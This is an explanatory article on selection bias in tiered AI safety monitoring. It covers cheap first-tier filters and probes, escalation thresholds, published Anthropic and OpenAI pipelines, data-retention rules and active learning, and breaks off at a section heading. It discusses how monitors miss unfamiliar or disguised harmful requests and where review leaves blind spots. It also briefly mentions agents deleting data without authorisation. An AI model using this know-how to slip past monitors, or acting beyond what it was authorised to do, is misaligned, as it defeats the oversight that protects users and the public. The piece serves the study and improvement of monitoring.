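# Selection bias in safety monitors trained on traffic that earlier filters passed on

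## Tiered monitoring and the bias it can create

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude check users' exchanges with them for signs of harm, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network. They use monitors, which are models or rules that classify exchanges as harmful or not, and often arrange them in tiers. The first tier is a filter that takes little compute and checks all traffic. It escalates suspicious exchanges, which means it passes them to a stronger monitor or a person. The rest, which it classifies as safe or off topic, is called unescalated traffic and normally gets no further check.

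Tiered monitoring saves a great deal of money, but it limits what a company can learn about its own mistakes. Trusted labels ("harmful", "harmless") go mostly to exchanges that the first tier escalated, and engineers may train and test the next monitor on those exchanges. If the first tier misses some kind of attack, the next monitor gets few or no examples of it, and a test on the labelled exchanges may not reveal the gap. Statisticians call this selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases examined differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about.

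### Why monitoring comes in tiers

The most obvious reason for tiered monitoring is the volume of traffic. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Running a capable monitor on every message is expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They also tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read the internal activations the main model has already computed, and give an illustrative added cost of 0.1% for a probe.

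They calculate the cost of two tiers as

total cost = cost of first tier + *f* × cost of second tier,

where *f* is the fraction of harmless exchanges that the first tier escalates. Take a probe at 0.1% and a second monitor as expensive as the guarded model itself, at 100%. If the probe escalates 5% of harmless traffic, the pair costs 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1%, where the strong monitor alone would cost 100%. Harmful exchanges do not appear in the formula because Cunningham and colleagues assume that they make up a negligible part of real traffic. In their experiments the best first tiers cut the cost more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance on a fixed set of test prompts.

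Their assumption about rarity looks reasonable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, and indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05%. These conversations, which OpenAI wants to detect, involve users in distress rather than attackers, but the figures give a sense of scale. When so little of the traffic matters, a strong monitor that reads everything uses nearly all its compute on harmless text. Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the tiered design to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that needed little compute discarded the vast majority of negatives.

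Tiers also reduce delay, because a second check can hold up the reply and only a small fraction of inputs get one. Human reviewers are even scarcer, and privacy rules limit what they may read. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, for example, took effect in June 2026 for organisations that had previously arranged for the company to keep none of their data. Under this policy, staff cannot read stored conversations by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

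A first tier can be crude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false alarm at this stage leads to a second look instead of a refusal, so a weak model can flag generously without annoying users. But it must avoid misses, because no later stage corrects them. If an attacker can make the weak model confident that a prompt is harmless, the stronger model never receives it.

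### One exchange, from prompt to training set

Suppose the first tier scores each user request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and escalates any request that scores at or above a threshold, say 0.3. It treats a request that scores 0.1 as harmless. The AI system answers that request, nobody reviews it, and the text may be deleted within weeks.

A request that scores 0.6 goes to the stronger monitor, which may clear it, block it or send it to a person, who reads the exchange and records a verdict. The exchange then joins the reviewed sample, the set of exchanges that received a trusted label from a stronger monitor or a person.

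Flagged conversations can then enter the next training set. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, which covers its consumer products, allows the company to use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. The policy does not specify how much of any monitor's training data comes from this source.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Sangfor, describes a fuller version of the loop. In its manual cycle, an in-house security team discovers a new attack, analysts triage it, annotators label fresh data, and engineers retrain and redeploy the monitor. Each new threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the staff could handle three or four a month. Some discoveries didn't depend on the filter, because the team also collected attacks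 from customers, staff who deliberately attack the system, new research papers and security forums. In one example, a bank notices requests for help with gambling that the monitor had allowed. A missed attack can therefore still reach the training set, provided that someone outside the pipeline notices and reports it.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall and precision measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the monitor then flags more exchanges, both harmful and harmless.

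Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of harmful exchanges in all traffic. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test catches every case and wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people, then among 10,000 people it flags the one who is ill and about 100 who are not. Its precision is about 1%, even though most people would call it accurate.

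To calculate precision, a team only needs to know which of the flagged exchanges were harmful, and reviewers look at those anyway. Recall also depends on how many harmful exchanges the monitor missed. A team that reviews only escalated traffic can therefore measure its first tier's precision quite well but has no direct way to measure its recall.

### A service with a million exchanges a day

In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 200 are harmful, a base rate of 0.02%. Of these, 160 belong to a familiar kind of attack, kind A, which was common when engineers built the first tier. The other 40 belong to an unfamiliar kind, kind B. The first tier escalates 50,000 exchanges a day, and every escalated exchange gets the correct label in review.

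| | Exchanges per day | Escalated | Not escalated | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind A | 160 | 152 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful, kind B | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Harmless | 999,800 | 49,844 | 949,956 | 5% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5% |

The pipeline catches 156 of the 200 harmful exchanges, a recall of 78%. The first tier's precision is 156 out of 50,000, or 0.3%, which is tolerable because its alarms only trigger a second check.

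But the 78% is an average of two very different rates, 95% for kind A and 10% for kind B. Kind B makes up 20% of the harm but only 2.6% of the confirmed examples (4 of 156), so someone who learned about attacks from the reviewed sample alone would think it much rarer than it is. Kind B also accounts for 36 of the 44 harmful exchanges that were not escalated. Those 44 are among 950,000 unescalated exchanges, about one in 21,600, so a reviewer who opened a thousand of these at random would most likely find no harmful ones.

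Collecting data for longer does not correct the bias. After 30 days, the reviewed sample holds 4,560 confirmed examples of kind A and 120 of kind B, the same proportion as on the first day, and another 1,080 exchanges of kind B have gone unlabeled.

The nearest measurement of a drop like the example's, from 95% to 10%, comes from web security. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied a fast filter that either closes a web request as harmless or sends it to a slower examiner. They left each of seven attack families in turn out of all the data used to build and tune the filter, and let it escalate at most 5% of harmless requests, much as in the example. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach private files outside a website's public folders. Over ten training runs, a filter built on the language model ModernBERT escalated 50% to 81% of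 these attacks when the family was left out, and nearly all of them when it was included. Many of the misses were not close calls, since the filter gave 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks a probability below 0.05 of being an attack.

So a filter can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar attacks, though 10% is a harsher assumption than these results support. The gap is not inevitable. Two commercial models in the same study, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family within the same limit, although the researchers had not trained them on any of the families. However, the models' makers have not disclosed their training data, which may well include these publicly known attacks. If it does, the families were not new to the models.

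Harmful requests to an AI system can be unfamiliar to a monitor in two ways, and Ming and colleagues encountered both. Sometimes a known harmful request is disguised, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese. In other cases the wording is ordinary, but the monitor never learned to treat the topic as harmful, as with the gambling requests. A filter that looks for unusual text might catch the first kind but is unlikely to catch the second. Ming and colleagues criticize an earlier design on these grounds. They argue that because it retrains only when a detector flags an unusual input, harmful content that looks like everyday traffic may never enter its retraining loop.

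The assumption of perfect review is also generous. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular model responses in mental-health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Real reviewers would mislabel some of the 50,000 escalated exchanges. The example ignores these errors so that all of its distortion comes from which exchanges the filter escalates.

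### Two senses of "let through"

Survivorship bias is a familiar form of selection bias that arises when people study only the cases that came through some selection and forget the rest. In the textbook case, Second World War engineers could inspect damage only on the bombers that came home. The word "survivor" is awkward in monitoring because the data contain the attacks that the first tier stopped or escalated, while the attacks that got past it, which would ordinarily be called survivors, are missing.

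The same problem arises whenever an outcome can be observed only for the cases that were let through. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in hiring, where an employer observes job performance only for the people it hires. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot fail to appear for trial, so nobody finds out whether that person would have appeared if released.

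For a monitoring team the direction is reversed, because it learns the labels of exchanges that its filter stops or escalates but nothing about those the filter lets through to the user. Similarly, insurers observe fraud only in the claims they investigate, as Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) explain in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. Child welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for cases they select for investigation, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023).

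The direction of the bias depends on which decision leads to a case's true label being discovered, not on the subject matter. Insurers follow the monitoring team's pattern, but other fraud detection follows the lender's. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes systems in which nobody ever verifies the cases classified as fraud, while those passed as genuine eventually turn out to be fraudulent or not.

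In all these examples, an earlier decision determined which cases have a known outcome, leaving those on one side of the decision unlabelled. Researchers call this selective labels. Verification bias, an older and related problem in medicine, distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only patients selected for a definitive examination have a confirmed diagnosis, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

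Lenders learn the outcomes of the applications they accept, while monitoring teams learn the outcomes of the traffic they flag, so different mistakes stay hidden from them. A lender sees its bad loans, since they go unpaid, but not the good customers it turned away. A monitoring team sees its false alarms, which use some computing and reviewer time, but not the attacks it missed, which are the mistakes it most wants to find. Lenders have worked for decades on estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, but a monitoring team that borrows their methods must first swap the roles of "accept" and "refuse".

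The service with a million exchanges a day raises three questions. What can engineers learn from the 50,000 reviewed exchanges about the 44 harmful ones outside them? If they retrain the first tier on what reviewers confirm, will four examples of kind B a day gradually close the gap, or will the new filter have the same gap? And what extra data would close it, given that every hour a reviewer spends on unescalated traffic is taken from exchanges that already look suspicious? Revelas and colleagues describe the insurer's version of this last problem as a trade-off between using past knowledge to catch fraud now and investigating to learn about new types.

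## How published systems decide what gets a closer look

The invented service in the previous section escalated 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic has measured almost the same share on real traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published a fair amount about the filters, thresholds and review rules that produce such figures. Most of this material concerns biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and it is detailed enough to trace an exchange through the pipeline and see where it can drop out.

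### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic uses monitors called Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) describes two tiered versions. Both check the user's request and the AI system's answer together, in batches as the system writes, so they can escalate an exchange before the reply is finished.

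The earlier version guarded Claude Opus 4. Its first tier was an internal model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, the small commercial model that Anthropic used to build the second-tier monitor. The researchers set the second tier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when it ran alone. They set the first tier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the safeguards. About 10% of traffic then went on to the second tier.

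The 10% is therefore the share of traffic that happens to score as high as the attacks the red team had collected, not a figure anyone chose. The rule ensures that the filter escalates most known attacks, but it guarantees nothing about others. If a red team had collected only kind A from the earlier example, engineers could follow the rule exactly and build a filter that escalates 95% of kind A and 10% of kind B. The rule's advantage is that it relies on red-team attacks, which a company can record whether or not a filter flags them, because it knows who its red-teamers are.

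Anthropic wanted a cheaper first tier because that tier accounted for most of the cost. If the second tier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first tier costs a third of a unit, and a tenth of the traffic needs both, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units, and the first tier accounts for 77% of it. Even a first tier that escalated nothing would reduce the average cost by less than a quarter.

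The later version replaces the first model with a linear probe. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the activations, which later layers use to work out what comes next. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*,

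where the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is a constant. A standard function then converts the score into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until harmful exchanges tend to score high and harmless ones low.

The probe is the entire monitor, which is why it needs so little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a mid-sized open model from Google. A small separate monitor would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

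Training a probe to work during a reply is difficult because each label in the training data covers a whole exchange, while the harm may appear only near the end. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its score over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm.

In the production version, the probe scores every exchange as Claude writes, and any exchange that scores above the threshold goes to a second monitor built from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic tested this in a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording the system's verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal.

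Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 got a second check. About 500 of those would have ended in a refusal, and the other 54,500 would have passed. The remaining 945,000 had only the probe's score. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain how they chose the probe's threshold in this version.

The second check does not start afresh, because the final score mixes both tiers:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second monitor's score.

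These are the scores before conversion into probabilities. If the system refused whenever the final score exceeded zero, it would refuse an exchange with a probe score of −1 only if the second monitor scored it above 1.22. A low score in the first tier therefore counts against a finding of harm in the second.

The researchers had a good reason to combine the probe with a separate monitor. On red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate monitor's than two separate monitors' scores agreed with each other, and the combination worked better than either part alone. That performance is what matters for blocking harmful replies, but if engineers later used the combined verdicts as training labels, they would partly be teaching a new probe to repeat the old one. Cunningham and colleagues trained their own probe on a larger monitor's scores, though the exchanges came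 from a synthetic data pipeline rather than from users.

The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate monitors did, so science is probably overrepresented among the harmless exchanges that get a second check. All these figures are for one model at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since released its Mythos and Fable models and describes additional safeguards for Fable 5 in cybersecurity and biology. The escalation shares for those models may be quite different.

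### OpenAI's topic filters

OpenAI's first tier sorts traffic by subject. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an early version. The card is the report on tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with a form of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. In this version, a fast classifier checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to the second tier, even if it is harmless.

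The second tier is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. It assigns the response to a category in OpenAI's list of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see the response. The categories range from general scientific explanation, through practical help that could be used for either a vaccine or a weapon, to help specifically with weapons. Both tiers check all of the agent's traffic (the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers), so a single conversation offers several chances to catch a problem.

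OpenAI set the topic filter's threshold using prompts and answers that resembled production traffic, with synthetic labels for whether each was about biology. It chose a threshold at which the filter caught at least 95% of the biology texts. Anthropic had measured performance against attacks, whereas OpenAI measured how well the filter recognised a subject in ordinary traffic. If 10,000 texts about biology include 10 harmful ones, a filter can miss all 10 and still catch 99.9% of the biology texts. The threshold rule allows this outcome, though it is unlikely because most harmful questions about biology are recognisably about biology.

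OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a safety model that anyone can download. The model is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that applies a written policy to a text. According to the announcement, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. To limit compute and delay, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers, tuned for high recall, to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then reviews that content.

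OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner much faster than the small classifiers, because staff can rewrite its policy without retraining it. The classifiers learned their task from thousands of labelled examples and need retraining before they can apply a new definition. If someone discovers a new danger within biology, OpenAI can update the policy, and the topic filter should already be escalating the relevant exchanges. If the danger is outside the covered subjects, a better policy doesn't help until there is also a filter that passes those exchanges on.

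OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that serves as a topic filter, escalating anything related to cybersecurity to a reasoning monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The categories again separate ordinary or educational work, riskier techniques that defenders also use, and plainly harmful actions such as stealing credentials. OpenAI's descriptions of its topic filters omit the share of traffic they escalate, so outsiders cannot compare them with Anthropic's 5.5%.

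OpenAI changed the first tier for later models. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards for GPT-5.6 added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse. Like Anthropic's probe, these classify patterns in the guarded model's activations. By September 2026, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the topic filter itself combined activation classifiers with an updated version of the older classifiers. A message goes to the second tier if any of these classifiers flags it.

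Combining classifiers helps more when they make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 5% of the relevant messages, the pair still misses 5% if both miss the same messages, but only 0.25% if their misses are independent. Anthropic's comparison of probes and separate monitors suggests that combining them does help, although Anthropic was testing for harm rather than subject.

For higher-risk uses, Astra also has activation classifiers that check for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. When one flags a reply, the system pauses it while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. These classifiers filter for harm, much as Anthropic's probe does. In January, Cunningham and colleagues contrasted their own first tier, which targets attacks, with OpenAI's topic filter. By September, OpenAI was using both methods,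 so that contrast was out of date.

### What topic filters and attack filters miss

The two methods leave different gaps in the reviewed sample. The invented cases below compare a topic filter for biology with an attack filter trained to detect requests for help with biological weapons.

| Exchange | Topic filter | Attack filter |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks how cells divide | Escalates it | Usually lets it pass |
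| A user openly asks for help with a biological weapon | Escalates it | Escalates it |
| A harmful biology question in ordinary wording, unlike any attack in the training data | Escalates it | May miss it |
| A harmful biology question in a text that does not look like biology | May miss it | Escalates it if it resembles a known attack |
| A user asks for help with stealing passwords | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |

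A topic filter copes well with new dangers in ordinary wording because it escalates all biology questions, whether dangerous or safe. It is more likely to miss disguised requests, since text that no longer looks like biology falls outside its subject. An attack filter may catch the disguise if its training data contained something similar, but it can miss a plainly worded request of a new kind. Neither filter in the table covers gambling, so both would have missed Ming and colleagues' gambling requests.

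The filters also differ in what engineers can learn from the exchanges they escalate. With a good topic filter, the second tier classifies nearly all biology traffic. The team can then estimate how much of it is harmful and may find unexpected kinds of harm, provided that the second tier recognises them. An attack filter mainly escalates exchanges that resemble known harm. A harmful exchange that looks harmless is therefore unlikely to reach the second tier, even though it would be the most useful kind for training a new filter. The drawback of a topic filter is that an expensive model has to check many harmless exchanges, such as homework questions.

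Neither method helps much when the harm comes from a combination of exchanges. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who spread individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts or products. A company has to look at more than one exchange to catch them.

### From flagged messages to flagged accounts

Flags on single messages can add up to a flag on an account. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI combines automated systems with human review by specialists in biological threats. It bans users who try to get help with a biological weapon and may notify law enforcement in extreme cases. For GPT-5.4, accounts that reach certain thresholds of flagged cyber content get a deeper automated analysis and sometimes a human review. Human reviewers therefore see only the traffic that remains after the topic filter, the reasoning monitor and the account threshold have each removed part of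 it. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, which vary by product.

Looking at accounts gives a filter more than one chance to catch misuse. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months, so a filter that misses one exchange can still flag a later one. If a filter escalates 10% of kind B and each exchange is an independent draw, the chance that it escalates at least one is 65% after 10 exchanges (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 96% after 30. If a review requires three flags, the chances of reaching one drop to 7% and 59%.

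But the draws are probably not independent. One person tends to ask about the same subject in similar words, so a filter that misses the first request may well miss the next. In the extreme case, the filter flags a tenth of kind B's users every time and the rest never, so 30 exchanges give no better chance of flagging a user than one. Real traffic presumably falls between this case and full independence. OpenAI once sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and every active red-teamer reached the queue for human review. That is encouraging, but red-teamers attack intensively and may not resemble a patient user with an unusual request.

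An exchange is also more likely to get a thorough check if the same account has raised flags before. OpenAI has widened the context its monitors use for users it assesses as high risk, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from those users. This is a reasonable way to stop a determined attacker, but the reviewed sample may then contain many exchanges from a few persistent users and almost none from users whose first request went unnoticed.

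What gets checked also depends on which product the customer uses. Astra has a separate misalignment monitor, which checks whether the AI agent is doing something its user did not authorise, such as deleting data. OpenAI runs this monitor in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and in the Responses API, which developers can use to connect their own software to the model. It does not run the monitor in the older Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI still monitors Responses API requests that have no lasting conversation identifier, but it cannot join them into a complete record or pause the conversation automatically.

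### Retention rules as a further filter

A monitor can check an exchange in real time without storing it, but a person who reviews it later needs a copy. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the AI company keeps none of their prompts and answers. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI limits human review of suspicious cyber activity to products without this arrangement. Where zero data retention applies, automated classifiers block high-risk cyber messages, except for users who have joined a programme for vetted security professionals. The human-reviewed sample therefore leaves out these customers even when filters flag their messages, which may be just as harmful as those that people review.

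In June 2026, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction with a 30-day storage rule for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the first two models under the rule, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and rules out zero data retention in any workspace with access to them. Automated systems check the stored data by default. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic was already storing.

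A June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to open a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The reviewers' software prevented them from copying or downloading anything. The July version, described in the previous section, gives a flag only as an example of a reason for access, which leaves room for other grounds.

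The difference affects whether staff can find out what the filters miss by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. Under the June wording, they could do this only with written requests from the customers concerned. Under the July wording, it is unclear whether they need those requests. Both versions restrict people, not software, so Anthropic could presumably run a stronger monitor over the unflagged conversations.

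Deletion then makes the older data more selective. Suppose the invented service deleted unflagged exchanges after 30 days, as Anthropic does, and its staff first heard of kind B on day 40. The 360 unescalated examples from the first ten days would be gone. Flagged exchanges from those days might survive if the service made a similar exception to Anthropic's, which allows flagged exchanges to be kept longer. A service can therefore have a complete record of the past month but only flagged exchanges from before then.

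Anthropic's safety argument for storing data is that some misuse, such as espionage by states and data extortion campaigns, becomes visible only when its systems can compare many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) adds the theft of customers' login credentials. A thief who uses a company's account can look like an employee until the pattern of activity becomes abnormal. Even an excellent check would miss such cases if the provider checked each exchange separately and discarded it at once. Storage would also let engineers run an improved monitor over the past month's exchanges to look for attacks that the previous one had missed.

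Privacy is also a concern, because many of Anthropic's customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to read this material, and an outside reviewer does not. A provider also cannot leak data it never stored. Customers told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data would mean notifying all their own clients and changing contracts.

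The low base rate strengthens the privacy case against reading conversations at random. At the invented service, nearly all the conversations reviewers read would be from people who had done nothing wrong. Privacy rules that let reviewers read only flagged conversations protect those people, but they also prevent reviewers from finding what the filter missed.

### When the customer reviews the flags

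In early September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store their activity records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic. The systems look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Organisations can choose customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately.

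Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed this reversal to pushback from businesses that wanted to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that these were large, self-selected buyers, so their wishes may not be typical of the market.

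Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system reached public beta in November. By then, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

This arrangement addresses most of the customer's privacy concerns and keeps the analysis across sessions that Anthropic wanted, but it makes the monitors harder to evaluate. A team that reviews its own flags can at least measure precision, as the previous section explained. Here the customer judges each flag, and the announcement doesn't mention customers reporting their judgments back to Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, but without some form of feedback, it would not learn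 which of its flags on this traffic had been right.

Because each customer holds its own records, its cleared staff can also read a random sample of the unflagged ones, which was not possible with central storage. A bank could do this without showing any documents to outsiders. It is unclear whether many customers would do so, and each would see only its own small part of the traffic, in which a rare attack might never occur.

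The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* notes that OpenAI has detailed technology comparable to Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, announced in August 2026, the company's staff do not see even flagged content. OpenAI therefore has only the automated verdict, and any mistake in it goes uncorrected unless the customer objects.

### Whether reviewed traffic feeds training

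The loop in the first section also had a step in which reviewed exchanges become training data for the next monitor. Anthropic's consumer policies permit this. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which a newer version has since replaced, the company removed the user's identity from flagged content before using it to train classifiers. Anthropic's *Model training notice* also lists flagged inputs and outputs among its sources of training data.

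These policies also contain a selection rule. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic trained on a conversation only if a system had flagged it, the user had reported it or the user had agreed to training. The later policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes, allows training unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content. The old rule therefore still applies to users who opt out. A harmful exchange that the filter missed stays out of the training data unless the user reports it, which an attacker has no reason to do.

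How much Anthropic uses these permissions is unknown. They do not apply to businesses in the same way, since Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

OpenAI is less specific. In the ChatGPT agent card, it promises to use discoveries from manual investigations to improve its automated detection, which could equally mean new training data, a new rule or a different threshold. The card also describes a team that repairs safeguards after an attack has succeeded, retraining a model if necessary. The team learns of attacks from production traffic about biological risks, from social media and from outside researchers whom OpenAI pays for reports. The last two sources can reveal an attack that every filter missed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team with a comparable role, which includes threat intelligence specialists and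 works to identify new kinds of misuse.

Other documents leave the question open. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to match the judgments of human experts but does not disclose where the cases they judged came from. If the cases came from flagged traffic, the sample could be biased even if every label were correct. The descriptions of the two-tier monitors for GPT-5.4 and Astra also omit the source of the monitors' training data. OpenAI did use production data in Astra's own safety training for biology, but that training teaches the main model to refuse and is separate from classifier training.

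The most detailed account, by Cunningham and colleagues, is some evidence against the loop. They trained their classifiers on synthetic data and suggest that data more representative of production traffic might yield better ones. They probably would not have listed this as future work if their classifiers had already been learning mainly from users' exchanges. The paper therefore does not support the idea that Anthropic's weapons monitors inherit the blind spots of earlier filters through their training data, but it does document a threshold that depends on which attacks the red team had collected.

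## How earlier classifiers shape moderation datasets

The recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI do not specify how much reviewed traffic ends up in the next monitor's training set. An older OpenAI paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), is more direct. It describes a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment that was trained partly on user text selected by earlier versions of the same classifier. In many public moderation datasets, too, an existing classifier, a keyword list or a panel of language models chose the examples. Anyone who trains on such a dataset inherits those choices, usually without seeing the text that was excluded.

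### OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI began with a large random pool of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the newest version of its classifier. It then used three methods in parallel to choose texts for human annotators. It took some at random, so that part of the data would match real traffic. It took others that scored above a threshold in some category, because they were likely to be harmful, and others that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After annotation, OpenAI retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

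In active learning, the current model selects which examples people label next. OpenAI used it because harmful text is rare. In a sample of user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%.

They also compared active learning with random sampling. Both runs began with 6,000 labelled texts from public sources. In each of three rounds, the model scored 500,000 production texts, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them, selected by that run's method. For each method, the table gives the share of labelled texts that were harmful in each of four categories, and the equivalent count per 6,000 labels, roughly the total from three rounds.

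| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Harmful texts per 6,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 89 against 1,532 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 33 against 385 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 against 111 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 against 40 |

About 40% of the texts that active learning chose were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The classifier also improved more in every category with the actively chosen texts. A model can learn very little from two hateful threats, so a team that wants to detect rare harm has to target its labelling.

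But the targeting depends on the current model's scores. If a harmful text scores 0.02 in every category, the model has classified it as harmless with high confidence, and only the random picks can reach it. OpenAI varied the mix of methods over time and did not publish the shares. If a tenth of the 2,000 picks were random, each text in the pool would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of being picked at random. The unfamiliar attacks in the earlier example, kind B, made up 40 in every million exchanges, so the random picks would find one about every 125 rounds.

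Some subcategories still had very few harmful examples after several rounds, and OpenAI added synthetic ones. The low counts could mean that those kinds of harm were rare or that the classifier was poor at finding them.

OpenAI's check on its annotators had a similar limit. For each category, auditors reread ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the model rated more likely harmful than not, because a random sample would have been almost entirely harmless text, on which nearly everyone agrees. OpenAI used the second group to estimate recall, but neither group could include a harmful text that both the annotators and the model had missed.

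Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out how this kind of selection distorts measurements. If a team averages a model's errors over the examples it chose to label, the result generally differs from the average over the whole pool. Weights can correct the estimate, provided that every example had a known chance above zero of selection. If the selection rule ignores some examples completely, even the corrected estimate is too low, on average by

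total error on the ignored examples ÷ number of examples in the pool.

At the hypothetical service, the first tier missed 44 attacks in a million exchanges. These were 22% of all the harmful exchanges, but an error rate that ignored unescalated traffic would be too low by only 0.0044 percentage points.

Farquhar and colleagues found that, in training, their correction helped simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or even harmful for neural networks, which sometimes generalised better from the skewed sample. A team can therefore have good reason to train on actively chosen data while keeping a random sample for testing. OpenAI tested its two runs on about 5,500 production texts. A random sample of that size would contain about two hateful threats, so either the result for that category is based on very few examples or OpenAI enriched the test set with such threats too.

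### ToxicChat and the texts nobody read

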